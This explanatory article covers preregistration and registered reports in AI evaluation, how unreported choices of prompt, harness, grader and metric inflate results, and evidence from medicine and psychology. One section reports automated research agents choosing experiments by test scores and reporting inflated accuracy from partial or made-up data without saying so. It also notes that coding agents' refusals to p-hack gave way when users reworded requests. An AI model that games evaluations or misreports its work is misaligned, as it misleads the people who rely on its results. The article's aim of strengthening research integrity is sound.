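# Preregistration and registered reports in research on AI systems

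## What preregistration and registered reports are

Preregistration is the practice of filing a time-stamped research plan, with the hypotheses, methods and analysis, before anyone knows the results. In a registered report, peer reviewers also judge the plan before the study begins, and the journal promises to publish the finished paper whatever the results. The first registries began in medicine, originally to help recruit patients for trials, and registered reports became common through psychology. Both fields came to use registration as a safeguard because a study's results tended to determine whether it was published, and in which version. Researchers who test AI systems have recently begun to use both practices.

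In a hypothetical but typical evaluation, a team wants to know whether a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs software) fixes more bugs when its prompt tells it to write its own tests first. With a plain prompt, the agent solves about half of the team's 200 bug-fixing tasks. The team tries ten wordings of the new instruction. Most score close to 50%, but one reaches 55%. Someone reads through the failures for that wording and notices six patches that fix the bug but fail an unrelated formatting check. The team decides to count these as successes, which raises the score to 58%, but doesn't rescore the plain prompt in the same way. In its paper, the team reports that test-first prompting raises success from 50% to 58%.

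Now suppose that the team files its plan first. The plan gives one wording in full, names the model version, counts a task as solved only if every check passes, and commits the team to comparing the two prompts over all 200 tasks. The registered wording scores 51%, and the paper reports no clear difference. A separate section adds that another wording, tried afterwards, reached 55%, and that formatting checks accounted for six of its failures. The agent's performance is unchanged, and others can still follow up on the promising wording, but readers can now tell that the 51% came from the planned test and the 55% from later exploration.

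### Two forms of registration

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, defines preregistration as a public commitment to hypotheses, methods and analysis plans before data collection. In practice the commitment is looser. Haber, Mellor and colleagues qualify their own definition in *Preregistration Essentials*, adding that most registries let researchers update a plan, with a record of when and how it changed, and that some let them keep it private for a time. Researchers may also depart from the plan. Any difference between the registered plan and what they did or reported is called a deviation, and they must disclose it and give the reason. They must also report all the planned analyses, including the uninteresting ones. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* lists this requirement as a key feature of preregistration.

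A registered report requires reviewers to assess the study plan, whereas a preregistration needs no review. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021), which proposes bringing both practices to natural language processing, explains that researchers submit a reasoned plan, revise it in response to reviews, and, once it is accepted, are guaranteed publication as long as they follow it. Journals call the review of the plan Stage 1, the promise to publish in-principle acceptance, and the later review of the finished paper Stage 2. Reviewers can therefore catch a design flaw before anyone spends money on computing time. Because the editor has already committed to publication, a null result is as publishable as a striking one, which preregistration alone cannot guarantee.

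Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, point out that writers disagree on whether "preregistration" includes peer review, so readers cannot tell from the word alone whether anyone checked the plan. Some plans are also checked without any journal promising to publish the results. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, describe a "managed" registry of this kind at the University of Edinburgh, whose administrators examine every confirmatory plan and have asked for revisions to almost all of them.

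### What a registry records

The shortest widely used form belongs to AsPredicted, a site that the Wharton Credibility Lab, on its page *Making Open Research Easy*, describes as asking nine questions and turning the answers into a short time-stamped document. The *Preregistration Template from AsPredicted.org* opens by asking whether any data exist already. "Yes" is a discouraged answer, and a third option, "It's complicated", obliges the researcher to explain why readers should still accept the registration. The form then asks for:

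- the main question or hypothesis
- the key dependent variable (the outcome) and how the researcher will measure it
- the conditions to which participants will be assigned
- the exact analyses
- the rules for outliers and exclusions
- the sample size, or what will determine it
- anything else worth fixing in advance, such as secondary analyses
- a title for the study

The wording assumes human participants, so it suits a test of a model alone less well than an uplift study, which measures how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on a task. Van Miltenburg and colleagues therefore rewrote the questions for their field. Their version covers the independent variable (such as the model architecture), the parameter settings, the choice of data and the split between training, validation and test sets.

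The non-profit Center for Open Science runs the other main registry, the Open Science Framework (OSF), which offers several forms. The standard form, in a copy from the University of Hamburg, also includes questions about the reasoning behind the sample size, the stopping rule, the type of study, and who will be blind to the experimental conditions.

A study that is preregistered and then abandoned leaves a public trace on OSF but may leave none on AsPredicted. A plan on AsPredicted stays private until an author publishes it, after which nobody can modify it, according to ZBW's *Three in One for Open Science* (2025). OSF allows an embargo of at most four years and then makes the registration public, as the Center for Open Science explains in *Future-proof your research. Preregister your next study*. Authors can withdraw an OSF registration, but the title, the contributors and any reason given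 remain visible, according to the help page *Withdraw a Registration*.

OSF is cutting back its services for lack of funds. The Center for Open Science's *OSF is Changing* announces that users cannot create new projects from 16 November 2026, and that existing projects become read-only after 19 February 2027. Preregistration itself continues unchanged. Evaluators who kept prompts, code and transcripts beside the plan will need to store them in another repository and link to it from the registration.

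A time stamp proves that a document existed on a certain day, but not that the study had yet to be run. Van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that a dishonest researcher could register a finished experiment, or file several plans and later reveal the one that matched the results. This is a bigger concern for a study of an AI model that anyone can query in an afternoon than for a clinical trial.

### Testing a claim and finding one

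A confirmatory study tests a claim that the researchers stated before seeing the data. An exploratory study looks for patterns or failures that nobody specified in advance, and so generates claims for later testing. According to the Center for Open Science, confirmatory studies mainly try to avoid false positives, while exploratory studies accept more of them to avoid missing something new. The same data cannot be used both to generate a hypothesis and to test it, because the pattern that suggested the hypothesis will also appear to support it.

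*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) first tested 14 existing models on two tasks, in 11 configurations each. On 25 March 2026, the researchers filed the finished protocol on AsPredicted, with a rule for which future models would be eligible. The confirmatory test used the first eligible model released after that date, Grok 4.20. The researchers also ran follow-up analyses on five later releases under the same protocol, but labelled these exploratory.

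It can be unclear whether a hypothesis came before or after the results. Suppose a researcher finds something unexpected in a model's behaviour and then discovers an old paper that predicted it. Søgaard and colleagues raise this problem, following the psychologist Mark Rubin's work. A dated plan shows what the researcher meant to test, but not who first thought of the hypothesis.

Exploratory research is mistaken for confirmatory research mainly because of researcher degrees of freedom, which are the defensible choices in design, analysis and reporting that a researcher can make after seeing results. Vaccaro lists some that are specific to AI experiments, including prompt wording, model choice, sampling settings, retry policy and the rule for parsing answers. For example, a team testing whether a model flatters its users could defend dropping the model's refusals, scoring them as honest or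 running them again. One complete set of such choices is called a specification.

P-hacking means trying analyses or settings until one gives the wanted result and reporting only that one. The name comes from the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no true effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as "statistically significant". For example, an evaluator p-hacks by running a deception test at six temperatures (which control how random a model's answers are) and reporting only the temperature with p = 0.03.

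HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", means presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had come before them. For example, researchers running an uplift study might find no gain overall but a gain among chemists, then write in the paper's introduction that they expected chemists to gain. Søgaard and colleagues distinguish HARKing, which changes the hypothesis to fit the experiment, from "fishing", in which researchers keep the hypothesis and change the experiment. They imagine two researchers, Ann and Bob, who both expect one training technique to beat its rivals but find that a rival wins on three datasets. Ann publishes this result as though she had predicted it. Bob tries other datasets until he finds three on which his preferred technique wins. Bob does more harm because his readers will choose the wrong technique, while Ann misleads hers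 only about how strong a test her result passed. Søgaard and colleagues conclude that registration should let researchers in Ann's position reclassify their work as exploratory without disgrace.

Publication bias affects whole studies, because positive results are published more often than null ones. For example, five laboratories might test the same defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), with four finding no benefit and only the fifth writing a paper. Preregistration at best lets outsiders notice that the other four studies existed. A registered report's promise of publication regardless of the results removes much of the reason to leave such studies unpublished.

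### How much a search inflates a result

Each unreported attempt is another chance of a false positive. If there is no true effect, a single test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time and a correct negative 95% of the time. The chance that k independent tests all come out negative is then 0.95^k, so the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^k.

Selecting the best score has a similar effect even when nobody calculates a p-value. Suppose a team tests ten equally good variants of a prompt, each on its own fresh draw of 200 tasks, and the true success rate is about 50%. The standard error of each measured rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. The scores will be roughly normally distributed around 50%, and the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The winner will therefore look, on average,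 about 5.4 points better than it is.

| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one false positive | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 points |
| 5 | 23% | 4.1 points |
| 10 | 40% | 5.4 points |
| 20 | 64% | 6.6 points |

Larger test sets help slowly, because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of tasks. With 2,000 tasks, the best of ten would still appear 1.7 points better than it is.

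Most teams, like the one in the opening example, run all their variants on the same tasks. The scores then rise and fall together, because an easy draw of tasks raises all of them, and this shared luck doesn't affect which variant wins. If the correlation between any two scores is ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which reduces it from 5.4 points to 3.8 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 2.4 at 0.8. For the usual two-sided tests, the percentages in the table also become upper limits. But if the 200 tasks happen to be easier than the work they represent, all ten scores will be too high, and comparing the variants won't reveal it.

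Preregistering a plan does not remove the problem of multiple testing. The Center for Open Science describes a researcher who registers 100 tests, reports all 100, and then discusses only the five with p below 0.05, which is the number that chance alone would produce. A plan with many tests needs a stricter threshold for each. With ten tests, a threshold of 0.5% per test keeps the overall chance of a false positive just under 5%. Checking results repeatedly as data come in also counts as multiple testing, but a plan can make it legitimate. *AsPredicted*, the 2015 post by Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson that launched the site, gives the example of a study that collects up to 60 observations per condition in batches of 20 and stops early only if p falls below 0.022. A researcher who has picked the best of several prompts has a simpler remedy, which is to run the winning prompt once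 more on a held-out test set, meaning tasks that nobody used while choosing it.

### Origins

Medical researchers set up the first study registries in the 1960s to help recruit patients for clinical trials. They began building registries to deal with unpublished null results only in the mid-1980s, according to *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019). Parapsychology already had a stricter scheme by then. In November 1974, in his inaugural address as professor of parapsychology at Utrecht, the psychologist Martin Johnson proposed that experimenters write the manuscript first, without the results and their interpretation, and begin the experiment only after an editor had promised to publish the paper "regardless of the outcome of the experiment". He and his colleague Sybo Schouten founded the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which from 1976 asked researchers to submit designs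 before collecting data. For some 17 years it published papers accepted in this way alongside ordinary ones. The journal did not review the finished papers a second time. As far as Wiseman and colleagues know, it did not keep the submitted designs either, so nobody can check how closely researchers followed them.

In medicine, a 1997 United States law required a registry for trials of experimental drugs against serious diseases. That registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened to the public in February 2000, according to *ClinicalTrials.gov Background*. Psychologists turned to preregistration after 2011, when a leading journal published nine experiments by Daryl Bem that seemed to show psychic ability, and critics noticed that their objections to his methods also applied to much respectable work. Researchers filed some of the first preregistrations on OSF in 2012. In 2013, *Cortex* became the first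 psychology journal to accept registered reports, at the suggestion of Chris Chambers, who had just joined its editorial board. More than 350 journals had adopted the format by 2024, according to PLOS's *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap*. AI research came to preregistration late. When van Miltenburg and colleagues searched the main archive of natural language processing papers for their 2021 proposal, they found four that mentioned preregistration, two of which shared plans of their own.

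## How unreported choices distort AI evaluation results

Adding a condition to a psychology experiment means recruiting and paying more people, but adding one to an experiment on a language model takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro argues that this low cost makes it especially dangerous to try variations without reporting them in experiments on AI agents. Standard benchmarks are also cheap to rerun, but their fixed test items and agreed metrics leave researchers less to adjust. Vaccaro lists 31 choices that researchers can make in experiments on agents, from the model family to the treatment of outliers, and many of them can't be detected from the published paper.

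Researchers have studied in some detail how prompts, automated graders and selective publication affect evaluation results. For harnesses there is one striking case, and few studies have directly measured the effect of computing budgets.

### Model, prompt, sampling and computing budget

The effect of a setting is easiest to see when researchers already know the correct answer. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* tested whether models could label 100 peer reviews as human-written or AI-written. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so presumably none were AI-written. With one prompt, which hinted that polished or generic wording might be a sign of AI, GPT-5.1 Chat labelled 8% of the reviews as AI-written, while GPT-5.2 Chat, released four weeks later, labelled none. A paper that reported only the GPT-5.1 Chat result would have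 given readers no reason to suspect a problem.

The wording of the prompt and the sampling temperature also changed the results. Without the hint, the share of reviews that GPT-5.1 Chat labelled as AI-written fell from 8% to 2%. With the same plain prompt, Grok 4.20 labelled none as AI-written at temperature 0 and 6% at temperature 2. The largest change came from batch size, which many researchers would treat as a minor detail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled no reviews as AI-written when it received them one at a time, but 13% when it received them in batches of ten.

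That 13% is the highest of nearly 200 results for this task, most of which were 0% or 1%. Picking one setting at random would probably have given a result close to the truth, but a researcher who kept trying settings could have found the exceptions.

The computing budget is the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), turns or tool calls that researchers allow an agent. Vaccaro warns that a larger budget can change an agent's strategy as well as its average score. Even an equal budget can favour one side. Suppose a team compares its own agent with a slower rival and, after some trial runs, limits both to 40 turns. If the rival usually needs 50, it will fail most tasks because it runs out of turns, although the comparison looks fair.

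### The harness

A harness is the software that gives a model tasks, tools and memory during a test and records its answers. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for the model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments that humans can solve. The model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% on a second harness, which used features designed by OpenAI to manage what the model keeps in its working context during a long task. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair basis for comparison with other models.

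Nobody hid anything in this case, but it shows how much a single choice can matter. Changing the harness moved the score by 37 percentage points, from 62.7% to 99.9%. Both scores are legitimate for different purposes. Someone ranking models needs the same harness for all of them, while someone assessing the most a model could do, perhaps in the hands of a criminal, should want the harness that gets the best out of it. The effort to get a model's best performance is called elicitation. A company would mislead readers if it printed the 99.9% beside its rivals' standard scores, and so would an evaluator who reported the 62.7% as the limit of the model's abilities. The gap may well be smaller on tests with short, self-contained questions, where a model has less to remember.

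### Retries, refusals, graders and metrics

Researchers still have to turn the model's answers into a score. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 25 wrong and refuses 15. It scores 60% if refusals count as failures and 71% if the researchers drop them. If they rerun the refused questions until the model answers, the score could be anywhere from 60% to 75%. Retrying failed attempts has a larger effect. An agent that succeeds on half its attempts will succeed 75% of the time if it gets a second, independent try.

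Invalid answers raise the same problem. In the peer-review study's second task, models read a person's food diaries for two consecutive days and judged which day was lower in calories. Models should choose the second day about half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest rate, choosing it in 62.9% of valid answers (39 of 62). The researchers reran each invalid answer once and excluded it if it was invalid again, a rule they had registered before testing later models. Without a registered rule, a researcher could have chosen whether to keep the result after seeing it.

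Many evaluations now use a second language model as the grader, for example to mark which transcripts contain deception. The best evidence on how far a grader's settings can change a conclusion comes from social science, where researchers use language models to label large collections of text. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models label the texts from 37 tasks that already had human labels, using five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels showed a significant difference that the human labels did not, failed to show one that the human labels did, or showed it in the opposite direction.

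The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about 50%. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, and they apply to researchers who choose a reasonable model and prompt without trying to cheat. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some classifications of political ideology. Missing a real effect was more common than finding one that didn't exist.

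Baumann and colleagues then asked what a dishonest researcher could achieve by choosing among the same models and prompts. At least one combination produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference. Where a real difference existed, some combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. With 18 models and at least five prompts, the researcher would have 90 or more combinations to choose from, far more than the "just a handful of prompt paraphrases" to which the paper attributes these results. Prompt wording explained less than 1% of the variation in errors, so much of the researcher's ability to manipulate results came from choosing among models.

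The error rates also depend on a strict definition of error. If the human labels give p = 0.04 and the model's labels give p = 0.06, the model counts as wrong, although the two results are almost the same. Error rates approached 70% for hypotheses near the 0.05 threshold. The models tested, which included Llama 3 and versions of GPT-4o, are also well behind today's best. Evaluators still have good reason to fix the grader's model and prompt in advance, because Baumann and colleagues found that readers can hardly tell a manipulated analysis from an honest one afterwards.

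The last choice before publication is which metric to report. Researchers testing a coding agent might report the share of tasks it solves at the first attempt, or "pass@5", the share it solves at least once in five attempts. If the agent has a 30% chance of solving each task on each independent attempt, its first-attempt score will be about 30% and its pass@5 score about 83%. Both metrics have sensible uses, but the results are distorted when the team picks whichever one makes its agent look better than a rival.

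### How a search can pass for a robustness check

These choices multiply. Vaccaro demonstrated this with anchoring, the tendency of people to let an initial number pull their later estimates towards it. If someone first asks whether a river is longer or shorter than 5,000 km, for example, people tend to give higher estimates of its length than if the first number had been 500 km. Vaccaro tested whether language models do the same, and varied six things:

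| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families | 9 |
| System prompt | Human-like persona, incentive for accuracy, or none | 3 |
| Distance of the anchor | High, medium or low | 3 |
| Delivery of the anchor | As a comparison, embedded in the text, or incidental | 3 |
| Estimation question | Five different questions | 5 |
| Outliers | Included or excluded | 2 |

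Multiplying the options gives 2,430 specifications. For each one, Vaccaro calculated an anchoring index, which is 0 when the anchor has no effect and positive when estimates move towards the anchor. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below 0, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. Depending on the specification, a researcher could report that language models share the human bias, lack it, or have the reverse bias.

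Readers usually trust a result more if it holds for several models. Vaccaro points out that a researcher could pick three models from different families that all happen to show anchoring, and present their agreement as a sign of robustness. In the experiment, nine models form 84 groups of three, and the other five choices can be combined in 270 ways, which gives 22,680 possible three-model checks. Sharing the code for the published check would let others reproduce it, but wouldn't show how many other checks the researcher had tried. A check on three models is much stronger evidence if the researcher named all three before running any of them.

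Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative and takes no position on whether language models show anchoring. Some of the spread in results probably reflects real differences. An anchor should not change a model's answer to a question it can answer reliably, but may change its answer to one it cannot. Reporting all 2,430 results could help explain when anchoring occurs, whereas reporting only a few hand-picked ones would hide the pattern.

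### Which results reach the public

Companies can also test several models and publish only the best one's results. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) documented this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of Chatbot Arena. On this popular website, users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model with a statistical method similar to chess ratings. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

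Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release in 2025, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of that year. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

To see what a company could gain, researchers submitted two identical copies of their own model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the site. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The margins of error overlap in both pairs. Because the Aya-Vision-8B copies were identical, the gap between their scores was luck, which a company could exploit by publishing only the higher score.

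Testing 27 versions could raise a company's best score through luck alone. Each score in the first pair had a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. If all 27 versions were equally good and had similar margins, the top scorer would average about 20 points above its true level. That would raise its expected win rate against an equal rival from 50% to only 53%, but it could move the model up several places near the top of a crowded leaderboard. Simulations by Singh and colleagues suggest larger gains, but the paper gives conflicting figures. In one passage, the gain is about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another it is about 50 points from testing twenty.

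A company that tests versions of differing quality tends to find a better one, so part of its gain in score is real, but part is still luck from picking the highest result. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They recommend that the site publish every score, including those of private versions, and ban companies from withdrawing any. Outsiders could then count the attempts, as they can with studies in a public registry.

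### Automated researchers

AI systems now carry out some of this research themselves. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can plan a machine-learning experiment, run it and write the paper. The researchers invented a problem so that the systems could not have seen it before. In this problem, a program must learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes.

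In their most direct test, Luo and colleagues examined how the systems chose which experiment to report. Researchers are supposed to make that choice using training and validation data, and to hold out the test data until the end. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments that the systems had run, each ranked from best to worst on all three kinds of data. They then reversed the order of the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. This change would not have affected the choice of a system that selected experiments properly.

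| Experiment selected, over 200 trials | Original scores | Test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2: best in training and validation | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2: worst in training and validation | 0% | 49% |
| Agent Laboratory: best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst in training and validation | 1% | 10% |

Both systems therefore picked winners partly based on test results, and The AI Scientist v2 did so heavily. This happened because the software's design gave the component that picks the winner access to the test scores. A developer could fix this particular fault by withholding the scores from that component.

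In another test, Luo and colleagues secretly made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong, so an honest method could score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded that limit in five of 20 runs and reported 100% accuracy in three of them. It had used only part of the supplied data or had made up its own, and the finished papers sometimes did not mention this. It had not trained on the test data. When choosing among 20 benchmarks, the same system picked from the easiest group 18% of the time if it was given only their names, but 47% of the time if it was also given the best previous scores. Agent Laboratory mostly picked from the top of the list, regardless of which benchmarks were there.

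The researchers found no sign that either system deliberately chose the more flattering of two metrics. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which metric the instructions mentioned first. Two systems from 2025 cannot represent all automated research, but the results show that software can produce the same distortions as p-hacking even when no one intends to deceive.

These faults are hard to spot in a finished paper. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to look for them in a collection of papers, half of which contained the fault in question. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also saw the code and the logs of every step. Even with the code and logs, it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound papers.

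Other automated p-hacking starts with a person's request. According to *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), Asher and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents' refusals to p-hack could fail if the user reworded the request, for example by asking whether there is a valid reason to leave out a particular date. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* cites the same work as evidence that AI systems p-hack without human direction, but a user who rewords a request until the agent complies is directing it. The researchers behind the first paper's A/B experiments, which compare two versions of a product, now audit their agents' completed sessions. They look for searches across metrics or time periods, exclusions added afterwards, and experiments extended once someone has seen the results.

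A registered plan can serve as a further check. For *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), AI agents helped design the experiments, wrote the code and drafted the analyses. The human researchers registered each experiment before opening the random seeds for its runs, tested every analysis script on cases with known answers, and checked every reported number against the original records. They report that their checks caught two errors, including an agent's draft that silently shortened the manuscript, but they don't say how much the registration itself contributed.

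### What a registered plan can and cannot fix

A preregistered plan prevents an error only if the researchers follow it. If they don't, anyone who compares the plan with the paper can still find the error. But neither following the plan nor checking the paper against it helps when the test itself is flawed. A team could register a deception test, follow the plan exactly and publish every result, and still learn nothing about deception because the grader's scores depended on the length of the answers.

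| Error | Effect of a registered plan | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the model, prompt, harness or metric after seeing scores | Prevents | The researchers commit to one option, or to reporting a whole set |
| Dropping refusals or outliers because it improves the result | Prevents | The rule for exclusions comes before the data |
| Stopping the study when the result looks good | Prevents | The plan fixes the sample size or a stopping rule |
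| Presenting a later hypothesis as a prediction | Prevents | The original hypothesis has a date |
| Leaving out a planned analysis | Exposes | Someone has to compare the plan with the paper |
| Abandoning a study after a null result | Exposes | Outsiders can see it only if the plan is public |
| Trying many prompts before registering one | Exposes | The plan must include an honest account of earlier trials |
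| Invalid measure | Leaves untouched | Researchers need separate evidence that the score reflects the ability or behaviour in question |
| Test items in the training data | Leaves untouched | The model may remember the answers; new or private items reduce the risk |
| Broken tasks | Leaves untouched | A faulty answer key gives wrong scores however carefully the team follows the plan; someone has to check the tasks |
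| A model that behaves differently when tested | Leaves untouched | Its behaviour in the test may not carry over to ordinary use |
| Fraud | Leaves untouched | Researchers can invent data or register a study they have already run; original records and independent replication make this harder |

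## What registration changed in medicine, psychology and economics

Whether a registered plan reduces bias depends on how much it specifies and whether anyone enforces it. Medicine, psychology and economics now have enough registered studies to check. Most checks compare how often registered and unregistered studies report a positive result, meaning one that supports the hypothesis or shows that a treatment works. Nearly all these comparisons are observational, so other differences between the two groups could explain the results.

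### Heart-disease trials before and after 2000

Medical researchers began registering trials routinely because journals and governments required it. The 1997 US law that led to ClinicalTrials.gov required registration only for trials of treatments for serious diseases. In 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes the editors of several leading medical journals, announced that its members would publish only trials that had been registered before enrolling patients. A 2007 US law extended the registration requirement to most drug and device trials after the earliest phase, and required many of them to post their results.

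The clearest benefit of registration is that outsiders can count trials. Hilda Bastian, reporting for PLOS on a 2024 Royal Society workshop about preregistration, explains that researchers and regulators can now see which planned trials never led to published results. This works because almost every trial is registered. In a field where few studies are registered, a registry cannot show how many went unpublished. Even in medicine, many people who could use the registries don't. In anaesthesiology, the worst case Bastian mentions, only 12% of systematic reviews (which gather all the studies on a question) included a search of trial registries.

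The best-known evidence that registration also changed results comes from large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the trial's main measure. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, two (8%) found a significant benefit, one found harm, and 22 found no clear effect.

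Kaplan and Irvin suspect that researchers on the earlier trials had more freedom to choose which outcome to emphasise. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If researchers could have presented that measure as the main result, about half of the later trials could have looked successful, which is close to the earlier rate. Publication bias is a less likely explanation, because 88% of the large trials in the sample were published. The later trials also did not face tougher comparisons, since the share that used a placebo rose only from 60% to 64%.

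The trials' start dates are a problem for this explanation. All 25 later trials were registered before publication, but 18 of them began before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, two of them in 1991, according to the dates Kaplan and Irvin list. Scientific American described the later trials as "conducted after 2000", which is wrong for most of them. The dates refer to the earliest funding, so some trials may have enrolled patients later. Declaring a primary outcome midway could also still have constrained researchers who had not yet seen the results. But only one of the 18 trials that began before 2000 found a benefit, as did one of the seven that began in 2000 or later. Positive results had therefore become rare among trials designed before the registry existed.

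Routine care for heart disease also improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an additional benefit, and the institute became directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials. Deaths from any cause offer a partial check, because researchers cannot easily redefine death. Five earlier trials found a significant reduction in deaths, compared with at most one later trial. A real decline in such findings would point to the treatments or to better routine care rather than to selective reporting. However, the difference could easily be due to chance, and 11 of the earlier trials either did not report deaths or were too small to detect an effect on them. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their study cannot show that registration caused the change.

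### Registered reports in psychology

The contrast is just as large in psychology. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the 71 registered reports published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Another count, cited in *Misaligned incentives in mental health research*, found null results in 60% of 127 registered reports.

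Scheel and colleagues did not match the two groups by topic or author, so registered reports may simply have tested less likely hypotheses. Journals have often used the format for replications, which researchers tend to attempt when they doubt the original finding. A short calculation shows how much of the gap this could explain. Let t be the share of hypotheses that are true, and w the power of the studies, meaning their chance of detecting an effect that exists. With the usual 5% threshold, the expected share of positive results is

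t × w + (1 − t) × 0.05

Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers were true, a positive rate of 96% would require 96% power, far more than most psychology studies have. The registered reports' rate of 44% is much easier to explain, because an unbiased literature with 80% power would produce it if 52% of the hypotheses were true.

If ordinary papers started with the same mix of hypotheses and the same power, only 44% of completed studies would have positive results. For 96% of published studies to be positive, a positive study would then need to be about 30 times as likely to be published as a null one. P-hacking and HARKing would lower the ratio needed. The calculation is rough, partly because Scheel and colleagues counted partial support as positive, which makes a high rate easier to reach. Riskier hypotheses may still account for some of the gap, but they cannot explain why the ordinary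 rate is so close to 100%.

Registered reports also leave little room for results to influence publication. *Misaligned incentives in mental health research* reports that editors at *Cortex* rejected about 90% of ordinary submissions, but 10% of registered reports at Stage 1 (before the results are known) and none at Stage 2 (after).

A format that yields more null results would not be worth adopting if the studies were also dull or badly designed. Rather than rely on the journals' judgements, Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021), in *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports*, asked 353 researchers to review 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers. About half of the ordinary papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the rest covered similar topics in the same journals around the same time. Each reviewer assessed one paper of each kind, in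 random order. They rated the question and methods before reading the results, so a striking finding could not influence those ratings.

The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) reports that registered reports scored higher on average than comparison papers on all 19 criteria, with a mean advantage of 0.46 on a scale from −4 to +4. The differences were substantial for the rigour of the methods and analysis and for overall quality, but the two groups were statistically indistinguishable on novelty and creativity. This offers some reassurance that reviewers will not approve only safe ideas, although a sample of 29 registered reports could miss a modest loss of originality.

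Using the same lead authors helps rule out the possibility that better researchers choose the format, but those authors may have registered their most carefully planned projects. Reviewers who recognised a registered report might also have rated it more generously because they approved of the format. Several of the researchers worked at the Center for Open Science, which promotes registered reports. The researchers describe the evidence as preliminary and call for a randomised trial.

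### How much detail a plan needs

The evidence for preregistration without peer review is weaker. Psychologists compared 193 preregistered studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 unregistered studies on related topics from the same years. The share of positive results was almost identical, at 69% and 68%. Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies, but the difference was not statistically significant. The preregistered studies were better planned. Researchers had calculated the sample size they needed in 55% of them, compared with 23% of the unregistered studies, and the median samples were 216 and 116 people.

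The two positive rates are not quite comparable. For preregistered studies, the researchers counted one result for each registered hypothesis. For the others, they had to count nearly every test in the results section, including minor ones that authors may not have meant as hypotheses. If authors p-hack their main results more than their minor ones, this would make the unregistered papers look less biased than they are. Vaccaro cites smaller effects and more null results in preregistered studies as early evidence that the reforms are working. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence on registered reports, but this comparison provides little evidence that preregistration alone is working.

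One possible reason is that many plans leave too much open. Economists often distinguish between registering a trial, which may require only a brief entry, and writing a pre-analysis plan, which sets out how they will define each outcome and carry out each test. In a 2024 study, Abel Brodeur and colleagues looked for signs of p-hacking in randomised trials in economics. The usual sign is that many more p-values fall just below 0.05, the threshold for significance, than just above it. There is no reason to expect this difference if researchers simply report what they find.

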